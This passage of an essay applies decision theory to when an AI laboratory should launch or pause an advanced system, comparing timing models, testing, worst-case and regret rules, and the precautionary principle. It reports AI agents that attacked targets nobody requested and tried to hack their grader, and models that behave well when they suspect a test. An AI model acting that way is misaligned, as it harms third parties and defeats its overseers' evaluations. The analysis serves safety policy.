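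A limited release is a compromise between the two ways of learning. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who can give a system to a small group of users, study the results, and then release or withdraw it. If *κ* users are needed to be certain of learning about the system's harms, a trial with a smaller number *n* has a (*n*/*κ*)^*α* chance of revealing them, where *α* is less than 1. A trial with one hundredth of *κ* users has a 10% chance when *α* is 0.5 and a 63% chance when *α* is 0.1. A small trial can therefore be very informative or nearly useless, depending on *α*, which nobody has measured for an AI system.

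When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real case. They also assume that developers expect their systems to do less harm than everyone else expects, so a company left to itself will test too little.

### When a pause teaches most

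Bostrom's basic timing formula assumes that safety work advances at a steady pace, but in his phased model the pace varies. In Phase 1, the system does not exist yet, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Phase 2 begins when the system is ready to launch. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, because researchers can study the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years, as the easier problems run out, and finally becomes very slow.

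The risk at launch depends on how long researchers have spent in each stage. If *r*ₖ is the rate at which risk falls in stage *k* and *t*ₖ is the time spent there, an initial risk *p*₀ shrinks to

*p*₀ exp(−*r*₁*t*₁ − *r*₂*t*₂ − …).

Suppose, for illustration, that in Phase 2 the risk falls at a rate of 75% a year for three months, then by 50% over the next year, and by 10% a year after that. A risk that starts at 50% falls to 35% after three months and to 18% after 15 months. Under the death rates in Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is then at 15 months, because another year at the slower pace would lose more lives than it saved. The windfall shortens the wait, which would be 9.4 years with steady progress of 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the windfall instead lengthens the wait from 8 months to 15, and the system launches at a risk of 7% rather than 19%.

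In Bostrom's own calculations, which also include discounting and risk aversion, the best option is usually to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. The pause should be shorter if nearly finished systems make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for instance by helping people build biological weapons.

In the model, it can also be best to speed up Phase 1 before pausing, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a laboratory plans to launch in three years and the risk today is 50%. If it takes all three years to build the system, with the risk falling by 10% a year, and launches at once, the risk at launch is 36%. If it builds the system in 21 months and spends the remaining 15 months studying it, the risk is 15%. The risk is lower, even though the launch date is the same, because more of the time falls in the period when safety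 work is most effective. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to speed up Phase 1 so much that the launch comes years earlier than it otherwise would, even with the pause.

Following only the first half of this advice would be dangerous. A laboratory that hurries to finish the system and then cannot pause, perhaps because a competitor is close behind, gives up Phase 1 safety work and gets no windfall. Bostrom assumes that company leaders or officials may have more control over a final pause than over the pace of development, which competition drives. But competition will continue once the system is ready. The faster approach also gives society less time to learn from living with weaker systems. Bostrom counts the same loss against pauses that end in a sudden jump.

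Amodei also thinks the value of a pause depends on which models researchers can study. He believes it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying them for alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

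This is an argument about quasi-option value. The value of a year's delay depends on how much there is to learn from during that year. The argument is more persuasive as a case for slowing down now than as a case against pausing in 2023. In the passage Gans quotes, the open letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Amodei himself values extra time for public deliberation, which could have begun in 2023 without a more capable model to study.

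Amodei also wants to slow down earlier than Bostrom, who would wait until the final system exists. One of Amodei's reasons is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. If he is right, some of what Bostrom hopes to learn in Phase 2 will come from systems that can do serious harm while they are being studied. Mistakes with today's models do less harm, but, as Yudkowsky objects, what researchers learn from a weak system may not hold for a strong one. A laboratory that takes both concerns seriously would spread its extra time over several generations of models instead of saving it all for the last.

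### Launching on evidence instead of a date

In the model so far, the laboratory knows the risk and chooses a date. In a further version, Bostrom supposes that it does not know the risk. When the system is ready, its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the true risk. Each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

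By the first test, safety work alone has lowered the laboratory's average estimate of the risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. A single pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. The tests are better at identifying the worst systems, which fail repeatedly.

Under the best plan in this model, the laboratory does not fix a launch date in advance but decides at each moment whether to launch or keep working, based on which tests the system has passed and failed so far. It usually launches within a year or two if the system keeps passing, and waits much longer if the system keeps failing. Compared with the best fixed date, this approach sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. Bostrom finds that it does better overall in every scenario.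 The margin is often small because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

A similar rule improves the running example. At 5% risk, a laboratory whose system passes the first test should launch, since a second year of testing would cut the plan's value from 66.95 units to about 60. If the system fails the first test, one later pass is not enough to justify a launch, but two are enough if each year of delay reduces the value by another 10 units and the tests' errors are independent. The chance of catastrophe after a fail and two passes is about 2%, and launching in that case adds almost 4 units to the plan's value. The laboratory would therefore launch after one year, after three, or not at all, and it could not know in advance which.

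### The evidence dilemma

Governments have a version of the same problem. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls it an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act early may lock in measures that turn out not to work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

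A laboratory that waits for evidence holds its system back, whereas a legislature that waits usually lets every laboratory keep releasing systems to the public while officials study the results. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo, rather than inaction as such. That means postponing publication when a model's weights are about to become public, but it may also mean postponing an open-ended ban with a large enforcement agency.

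The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to repeal or that produce evidence themselves. A rule that companies must report serious incidents does little harm if the danger proves small, and it shortens the wait for evidence if the danger is real. A short, fixed pause can also produce evidence if researchers have planned the tests they will run. A pause without such a plan is the untested year in the running example, which led to a loss of 9.5 units and gave the laboratory no new evidence.

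### Tests that a model can recognise

All these calculations assume that a dangerous system behaves dangerously when tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reported in 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. It found that a leading new model very often considered that it might be in a test when it was in one. In the OpenAI incident, according to Amodei, the agents tried to hack into the "grader" scoring their performance.

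A test becomes less reliable when unsafe models behave well only because they suspect that researchers are watching. A safe model may suspect this too, but it behaves as it always does, so its result is still accurate. Suppose that a share *a* of unsafe systems behave well for this reason and always pass, while the test still misses 20% of the rest. In the running example at 5% risk, waiting for the test remains better than launching now as long as *a* is below about 55%, so the test may be worth a one-year delay even if half of all unsafe systems can fool it.

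This margin shrinks quickly as the risk rises. At a 20% risk, the laboratory should not launch without a test, and a pass justifies a launch only if the test misses fewer than about 32% of unsafe systems. The laboratory can tolerate an *a* of no more than about 16% at that risk. A laboratory that considers its system riskier needs a test that is harder to fool, but the systems it considers riskiest are likely to be the best at recognising a test.

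Repeating the test does not help much either. The rule that allowed a launch after a fail and two passes assumed that the test's mistakes were independent. If a model learns to recognise a family of tests, it will pass all of them for the same reason, and the laboratory will learn little more from ten passes than from one. Researchers would learn more from other kinds of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary work, or an examination of its internal workings that does not depend on how it chooses to act. They can also plant a known flaw in a model, give it reason to hide the flaw, and count how often the test finds it. This would let the laboratory estimate the miss rate, on which its decision depends, although a model with a planted flaw may hide it less well than one whose flaw arose in training.

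## Choosing when the probabilities are contested

A laboratory may not have to settle how likely catastrophe is before it chooses. It may only need to know whether the probability lies above or below certain thresholds. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, launching now in the running example is worth 100 − 1,100*p*. Testing first, with a year's delay and a test that fails 10% of safe systems and misses 20% of unsafe ones, is worth

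(1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 90 − *p* × 0.2 × 1,000 = 81 − 281*p*.

Never launching is worth 0, so launching now is best if *p* is below about 2.3%, testing first is best from there up to about 28.8%, and never launching is best above that.

A dispute about *p* matters for this decision only if it puts people on different sides of a threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 25% should both test first, because both figures lie between the thresholds. Many published estimates do too, including the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 10–25%. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% would justify launching now, and Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% would justify never launching.

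People still have to agree on how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. If it were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the thresholds would fall to about 0.24% and 3.9%, and Hinton's estimate would justify never launching. If it were 100 units, they would rise to 19% and 80%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives similar break-even risks for a whole society. With moderate risk aversion and economic growth of 30% a year from AI, society should accept no more than about a 0.28% chance that the system is misaligned from the start. With somewhat stronger risk aversion, it should often accept no risk at all.

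If the probability range includes a threshold, the laboratory needs another way to choose. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the usual first step as discarding any option that another option always matches and sometimes beats. For the range from 1% to 20%, the laboratory can discard never launching, because testing first is worth more at every probability in that range. For the range from 0.4% to 50%, each of the three options is best at some probability. Dominitz and Manski say that there are then reasonable ways to proceed but no single best one.

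The rules below compare policies that the laboratory fixes in advance. A laboratory that tests first therefore acts on the test result, whatever else people come to believe during the year.

### Averaging the estimates

One approach is to combine the estimates into a single figure. The philosopher John Broome recommends using best guesses for climate policy, even where the evidence does not determine the probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value.

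If the laboratory gives equal weight to the two ends of each range, the average is 10.5% for the narrower range and 25.2% for the wider one. Testing first is best in both cases, at 51.5 and 10.2 units respectively. For the wider range, it remains best as long as the 50% estimate gets between about 4% and 57% of the weight.

The statistician L. J. Savage gave an argument that makes averaging hard to avoid. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 70% chance that the correct risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 20%. The rules of probability then give it a single figure:

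(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 6.7%.

It cannot consistently accept those weights and reject the average, so critics of averaging have to reject the weights. Dominitz and Manski warn against "incredible certitude", their term for firm conclusions drawn from assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. They extend the warning to researchers who weight several rival assumptions, since there is often little basis for choosing the weights. Mogensen and Thorstad add that the policy that is best under our best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence does not rule out.

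An average also hides disagreement. If everyone at one laboratory puts the risk at 10.5%, while half the staff at another say 1% and half say 20%, both laboratories calculate the same value for every option. But the second would gain from a study that showed which half was right. If the answer was 1%, the laboratory could launch at once and gain 10.8 units more than by testing. The study is therefore worth 5.4 units on average, before subtracting its cost. If the estimates were 0.4% and 50%, the study would be worth almost 38 units.

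Someone who favours averaging can reply that the laboratory should use the average only to make the choice and keep the separate estimates, so that it can still work out what a study would be worth. This does not help staff who think the weights are wrong. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 50% has little reason to accept a policy just because more optimistic colleagues lowered the average.

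### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin expected value doesn't require weights. The laboratory calculates each option's expected value at the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then chooses the option with the highest result. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value.

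A bet on coloured balls shows why people might choose this way. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. No single probability explains this, because red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. The preference makes sense if people think each colour's chance there could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, since either colour might then have only a 40% chance.

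In the running example, the worst values for the narrower range are −120 for launching now, 24.8 for testing first and 0 for never launching, so the laboratory should test first. For the wider range they are −450, −59.5 and 0, so it should never launch.

Under maximin, the laboratory gives up testing once the top of its range passes 28.8%. One adviser who persuades it to take 30% seriously can therefore change the decision, even if a hundred others say 5%. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives extreme probabilities too much power. *Certified Decisions* (2025) similarly notes that, with enough ambiguity, people who care only about the worst case will always default to the safe action.

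Supporters of maximin can reply that a probability range should not include every figure anyone has mentioned, and that the laboratory can exclude an estimate if the evidence counts against it. This is fair where the evidence is good. For AI, the range is wide because the evidence rules out so few estimates, and people who want a particular decision will argue about which ones to include.

Never launching also looks safe partly because the example fixes its value at 0. Suppose that a world without the system might be worth as little as −120 units because of wars or diseases that AI could have prevented. If *p* is 50%, a laboratory that tests first will shelve the system 45% of the time, so the worst value of testing first becomes

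−59.5 − (0.45 × 120) = −113.5.

The worst value of never launching is now −120, so a laboratory that follows maximin should test first. Concern about the worst case can favour action in climate policy too. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024) models a planner who worries that the available climate and economic models may be wrong. The planner cuts emissions immediately and invests heavily in clean technology, and greater concern about uncertainty increases that investment.

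The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule that counts the best case as well. If *α* is the weight on the worst case, an option's score is

*α* × (worst value) + (1 − *α*) × (best value).

With equal weights and the wider range, testing first scores 10.2, never launching scores 0 and launching now scores −177. The laboratory should switch to never launching only if *α* is above about 57%. Averaging gives the same result because launching now and testing first both do best at the bottom of the range and worst at the top. But the earlier weights measured how much the laboratory believed each estimate, whereas *α* measures how cautious it wants to be, so no evidence can show that a particular *α* is correct.

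Mogensen and Thorstad object that Hurwicz's rule still ignores everything between the extremes. It would rank two tax policies equally if they did equally well in the best case and equally badly in the worst, even if one did much better under moderate market failures. This problem cannot arise in the running example, where each option's value changes linearly with *p*, but it could once a laboratory allows for other unknowns.

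### Keeping regret small

Savage also proposed judging an option by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option at the same probability. At a 20% risk, launching now is worth −120 units and testing first is worth 24.8, so the regret from launching is 144.8. Under minimax regret, the laboratory chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret across the range.

| Probability range | Option | Value at the average of the two ends | Worst value | Largest regret |
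|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | Launch now | −15.5 | −120 | 144.8 |
| | Test first | 51.5 | 24.8 | 10.8 |
| | Never launch | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 0.4% to 50% | Launch now | −177.2 | −450 | 450 |
| | Test first | 10.2 | −59.5 | 59.5 |
| | Never launch | 0 | 0 | 95.6 |

Minimax regret favours testing first for both ranges. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. For the wider range, a laboratory that follows maximin would never launch, because testing could lose 59.5 units. One that follows minimax regret would test first, because it also counts the 95.6 units it would forgo by never launching if the risk were only 0.4%.

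Minimising regret gives the laboratory a reason to gather information even when it cannot rule out the worst outcome. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers minimax regret to a worst-case rule for this reason. Minimax regret penalises ignoring data that could have been very informative, whereas a worst-case rule can make the choice trivial.

The laboratory can also combine rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain quantities within each climate model, then minimises regret across models whose structure is disputed. The laboratory could similarly average over its test's error rates, which it can partly measure, and minimise regret across disputed estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

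Minimax regret still depends on the ends of the range. If the bottom is 0.4%, the laboratory should never launch once the top passes about 63%. A laboratory that took Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95% seriously should therefore never launch under either maximin or minimax regret.

Adding an option can also change the choice between the others. Suppose the laboratory, using the wider range, considers campaigning to shut down every similar system in the world. The campaign is worth 40 units if the risk is 50%, but −20 if it is 0.4%. At a 50% risk, testing first now falls 99.5 units short of the best option, so its largest regret rises from 59.5 to 99.5. The largest regret is still 95.6 for never launching and is 115.6 for the campaign. The laboratory should now choose never to launch instead of testing first, although it has rejected the campaign and learned nothing new about the system.

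Lempert and two colleagues argued for using regret anyway, because decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives they had. On that view, the campaign is relevant because it shows how much better the laboratory could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding this kind of reversal matters more, since anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. They also doubt that regret measures what is bad about a catastrophe, because a planet becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, and in that case there would be no regret.

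Applying minimax regret again after the test can also reverse the laboratory's plan. With the wider range, the laboratory should test the system and launch it if it passes. A pass lowers its highest estimate from 50% to about 18%, and its lowest from 0.4% to about 0.1%. Under the new estimates, launching could fall 108 units short of the best choice, and shelving the system only 89. By the same rule, the laboratory should now shelve the system even though it passed, which makes the year of testing pointless.

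This does not happen with the narrower range, where launching after a pass is worthwhile at every remaining estimate. Averaging also avoids the problem if the laboratory updates its weights as well as its estimates. A laboratory that uses minimax regret over a wide range must commit to the policy before it sees the result, and then keep to it.

### Looking for a plan that rarely fails

Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts use a computer model to test several plans against many possible futures and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. They can then improve the plans and test them again.

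An early study by David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. They calculated each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions, which represented the futures they could not examine. The combination did best when both severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were at least moderately likely. Robalino and Lempert did not have to estimate how likely these were. Their results, like the thresholds for launching, showed the probabilities at which the best choice would change.

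The method is useful when the laboratory is unsure about several things at once. Suppose the risk could be from 1% to 20%, and the test might miss from 20% to 60% of unsafe systems. Testing first does badly when both figures are high, and is worth −55.2 units at the top of both ranges. The laboratory could improve the plan by measuring the miss rate with planted flaws and shelving the system if the test misses more than about a third of them.

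The worst value would then rise from −55.2 to about 0. But if the test proved poor and the real risk was only 1%, the laboratory would forgo 89 units by shelving the system, so its largest regret would rise from 55.2 to 89. Robust decision making shows this trade-off and leaves the people in charge to decide which danger they mind more. It may also help people who disagree to discuss a shared decision. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) proposes such methods for investments on which people have different priorities and views.

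Researchers in this tradition often recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If the laboratory wants an expected value of at least 20 units, testing first meets that target at any risk up to 21.7%, which covers about 43% of the wider range. Launching now meets it in 14% of the range, and never launching does not meet it anywhere in the range.

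Mogensen and Thorstad defend this rule by comparing it to an election in which each probability in the range has a vote. If each vote goes only to the option that is best at that probability, testing first gets about 53% of the votes, never launching 43% and launching now 4%. But if the laboratory lists a quick test and a thorough test as separate options, and they split the testing vote equally, each gets about 27%. Never launching then wins, even though testing is still better than never launching at the same probabilities as before. Satisficing works like an election in which voters can approve of several candidates, so similar plans do not take votes from each other.

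This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is a fixed value. Lempert and colleagues usually look for plans with low regret instead, so adding an option can change what counts as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend dropping the regret standard.

Measuring how much of the range an option covers may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. The 43% figure for testing first gives equal weight to every percentage point of risk. If the laboratory instead gives equal weight to every doubling of the risk, the figure is 83%. Savage's argument for averaging might therefore apply to these weights too.

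Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, which is that no probability in the range may be the true one, and holding a range may itself be the right response to poor evidence. In that case, the 43% is not the chance that anything is true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct value to find.

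The choice of standard can also decide the result. If the laboratory requires an expected value of at least 0, never launching meets the standard everywhere in the wider range and wins. If it requires at least 1 unit, never launching doesn't meet the standard anywhere in that range, and testing first wins. The person who sets the standard then has as much influence as the person with the highest estimate has under maximin. A laboratory should therefore set the standard before anyone calculates which option meets it.

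### Studies of AI policy

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, uses robust decision making to compare 81 packages of incentives for automation across thousands of possible futures. The study distinguishes between using AI for work that people do now and improving processes that are already automated. Every best-performing package included strong incentives for such improvements, whichever objective Sytsma used. Very rapid growth required more specific policies and technological conditions than moderate growth did. Sytsma measures income growth and inequality but does not compare ways of avoiding a catastrophe. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) also examine scenarios, for the US economy and federal debt, and conclude that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable.

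Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a problem closer to the launch decision. A regulator limits how fast a company can expand a technology that the company cannot later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may suffer less of the harm or receive more of the gain than society does. The regulator sets the limit at the speed she would choose if the decision were hers alone, and adjusts it as new information arrives.

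Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guarantee than this limit against the worst combination of what the company knows and what it wants. A company that goes more slowly than the limit does so because it sees value in waiting for news, and society benefits too. With finitely many technology levels, the limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later, so it avoids the kind of reversal that can lead a laboratory to ignore a passed test. But the limit depends on a starting probability of harm that the regulator and the company share, so the result does not show what to do when that probability is disputed.

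Gan's finding that safety research must be at least 57% as productive as expected comes from a worst-case calculation. The most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the laboratory's computing power, this would take at least 17.2 months at the expected productivity, which is 57% of the 30 months available before the deadline. A worst-case guarantee requires a limit on how bad the worst case can be, so a regulator that cannot rule out productivity close to zero cannot promise to limit both the danger and the delay.

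*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to prepare for several plausible and consequential scenarios instead of building policy around one forecast. It also advises them to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A laboratory could do the same with the thresholds in the running example by stating in advance what evidence would move its estimate above 28.8% or below 2.3%.

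### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation. Suppose somebody claims that a launch has a one in a billion chance of costing a trillion units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, the same as if the catastrophe in the running example were certain, even if nobody has any evidence for this. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some people concerned with the distant future rely on rough calculations of this kind and worry too little about the uncertainty as long as the numbers are enormous.

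Enormous possible gains raise the same problem. Under some assumptions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a future with advanced AI has infinite value, so society should build it at any risk short of certain doom. Hardly anyone who objects to letting tiny probabilities of disaster decide the choice would accept that conclusion either.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the cut-off would have to apply to the combined risk from a whole series of decisions. Otherwise, a developer who ignores every risk below one in 1,000 could take a risk of one in 2,000 each day and have about a 17% chance of disaster within a year. Another solution is to limit how much any outcome can count, though people may disagree about where to set the limit.

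The objection is weak against a risk of several percent. A 5% chance is almost twice the chance of throwing a double six. The case for testing first at that level does not depend on a vast loss, since in the running example the loss from a catastrophe is only ten times the gain from a safe launch. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is about one in 800, and few people would board an airliner with that chance of crashing.

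Critics could answer that estimates of several percent are also guesses. That is a good reason to use a range, but weak evidence for a probability does not make the probability small. Ord and colleagues showed for safety reports that allowing for the chance that the argument behind a very low risk estimate is wrong usually raises the estimate.

The objection is much stronger against arguments that depend on the size of the distant future. In the earlier example of a future lasting a billion years, cutting extinction risk by just over one in a billion would justify a year's delay. No test could detect such a small reduction, so people could use the argument to defend almost any delay. A laboratory has a better case for waiting if it can point to a reduction large enough to check, such as the fall from 5% to 1.2% when a system passes the test in the running example.

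## Deciding who has to prove what

People debating AI in public argue more often about who has to prove their case than about decision rules, which they seldom compare. When the evidence is poor, who has the burden of proof can settle the decision. In the running example, launching now is best if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.3%, and the narrower probability range runs from 1% to 20%. If the laboratory has to prove that its system is safe, it must test first, because it cannot rule out 20%. But it may launch if its critics have to prove that the system is dangerous, since they cannot rule out 1%.

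The precautionary principle is a family of rules that favour restricting an activity that may cause grave harm, even before anyone has proved the harm. Under the proactionary principle, people are free to innovate unless someone can justify a restriction, taking into account the harms and lost benefits that the restriction itself would cause.

### Forms of the precautionary principle

The best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This was a response to past failures, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. Decision-makers disregarded the danger while the link to lung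 disease was unproven, and by the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this weak form a truism, because people buy smoke detectors without proof that their house will burn. He still finds it useful against anyone who demands certainty. In one poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. For AI, the weak form rules out the argument that governments should do nothing until somebody proves that AI could cause extinction, but it does not tell a laboratory whether to launch. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, goes further than the weak form and argues for an international obligation to regulate the risk of extinction.

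In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Some versions bar an activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause damage.

Other writers have tried to keep the precautionary principle strict while limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses the maximin rule only under conditions that John Rawls proposed for it. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* matches the precaution to the threat. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for ruin, meaning a total and irreversible loss such as human extinction.

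| Form | What triggers it | What it demands | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Nobody may use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Evidence that the threat is minor or the measures cost too much |
| Strong (Wingspread and stricter versions) | A plausible threat of harm | Precautions, up to a ban | Proof of safety from whoever proposes the activity |
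| Gardiner | A realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome, unreliable probabilities, and little interest in gains beyond what the safest option guarantees | The option with the best worst case | Evidence that one of these conditions does not hold |
| Steel | A type of harm and a level of evidence, both chosen for the case | The cheapest precaution that the same rule does not also forbid | Evidence that the threat falls short of the chosen level, or that the precaution reaches it |
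| Taleb and colleagues | Any genuine risk of ruin on a global scale | Avoiding the action, or changing it so that ruin is impossible | Near-certainty that the action is safe |

Defenders of the strong form usually have a risk threshold in mind, though critics often take it to require absolute proof of safety, which would stop all progress. Even a threshold can come close to a ban if it is strict. Suppose a regulator requires the chance of catastrophe to be below one in 10,000. If the risk starts at 20%, a system in the running example would have to pass six yearly tests in a row, even if the tests' errors were independent. About 47% of safe systems would fail at least one.

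The burden of proof also affects who does the research. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri therefore proposes dividing the burden. Those who want to regulate an activity would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would have to supply information about the activity to get approval.

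Taleb and colleagues rely on two arguments for their much stricter standard. The first is that small risks add up, so anyone who keeps taking even a one in 10,000 chance of ruin is almost certain to be ruined eventually. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. The argument fails if the risk shrinks quickly. If a first launch carries a 1% risk and each later launch carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many launches follow.

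Their second argument is that extinction destroys the whole future, so the harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a disaster there would be local and people could recover from it. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, though, because these can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

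A superintelligence that could kill everyone would clearly meet Taleb and colleagues' trigger for restriction, but it is much harder to see what evidence would lift the restriction. They do not accept that an action is safe just because it has not caused ruin so far, and they think controlled experiments cannot reveal everything that may go wrong in a complex system. They trust natural processes because life has survived them for billions of years. No new technology can have such a record, so in practice it may never reach the "near-certainty" they require.

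### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein objects mainly to the strong form, which he takes to demand regulation of any scientifically plausible danger, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union relocated some 400,000 people, and the anxiety, depression and suicides that followed may have outweighed the harm that the relocation prevented.

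If a possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the precautionary principle forbids an activity, regulating it, and doing nothing, since each carries some risk. Sunstein writes that the principle "leads in no direction at all". He thinks people find it helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice a loss more than a benefit they never received, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

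The objection applies both to launching AI and to restricting it. A launch might kill everyone. A ban would leave in place the diseases that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would cure, and a pause might end in a sudden jump in capability. Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, since most versions cover only grave harms, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Limiting the principle to grave harms does not help much here, because both launching AI and restricting it might lead to one. Someone would still have to compare the risks to show that they are unequal.

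Gardiner avoids the problem by narrowing the principle. When all his conditions hold, the safest option has an acceptable result and people give up little by choosing it, as they do when they buy insurance. Clarke, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this version avoids the paradox but covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. Steel objects that it covers only the easy cases, so the principle adds nothing, because almost any decision rule will recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe.

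AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions. The probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers suggests that the danger is at least realistic. The hardest condition to meet is that people must care little about the gains they give up. If a successful launch would bring centuries of life, as Bostrom assumes, most people would care a great deal. If it would mainly make them richer, the condition is easier to meet, as most of Jones's results for wealth alone suggest.

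As Steel describes Gardiner's rule, a precaution must give up little and be certain to work. No option for AI clearly meets both conditions. Never launching this system guarantees that it will not cause a catastrophe, but gives up all its benefits. A short pause gives up little, but the system could still cause a catastrophe once it is launched.

Steel's own answer is to require consistency, so a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Suppose, for illustration, that launching now has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a worldwide ban with no end date has a 1% chance, and a two-year pause has a 0.1% chance. If any credible chance of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the rule forbids all three. If the chance must be at least 0.5%, the rule forbids the launch and the ban but allows the pause, so it can consistently justify the pause.

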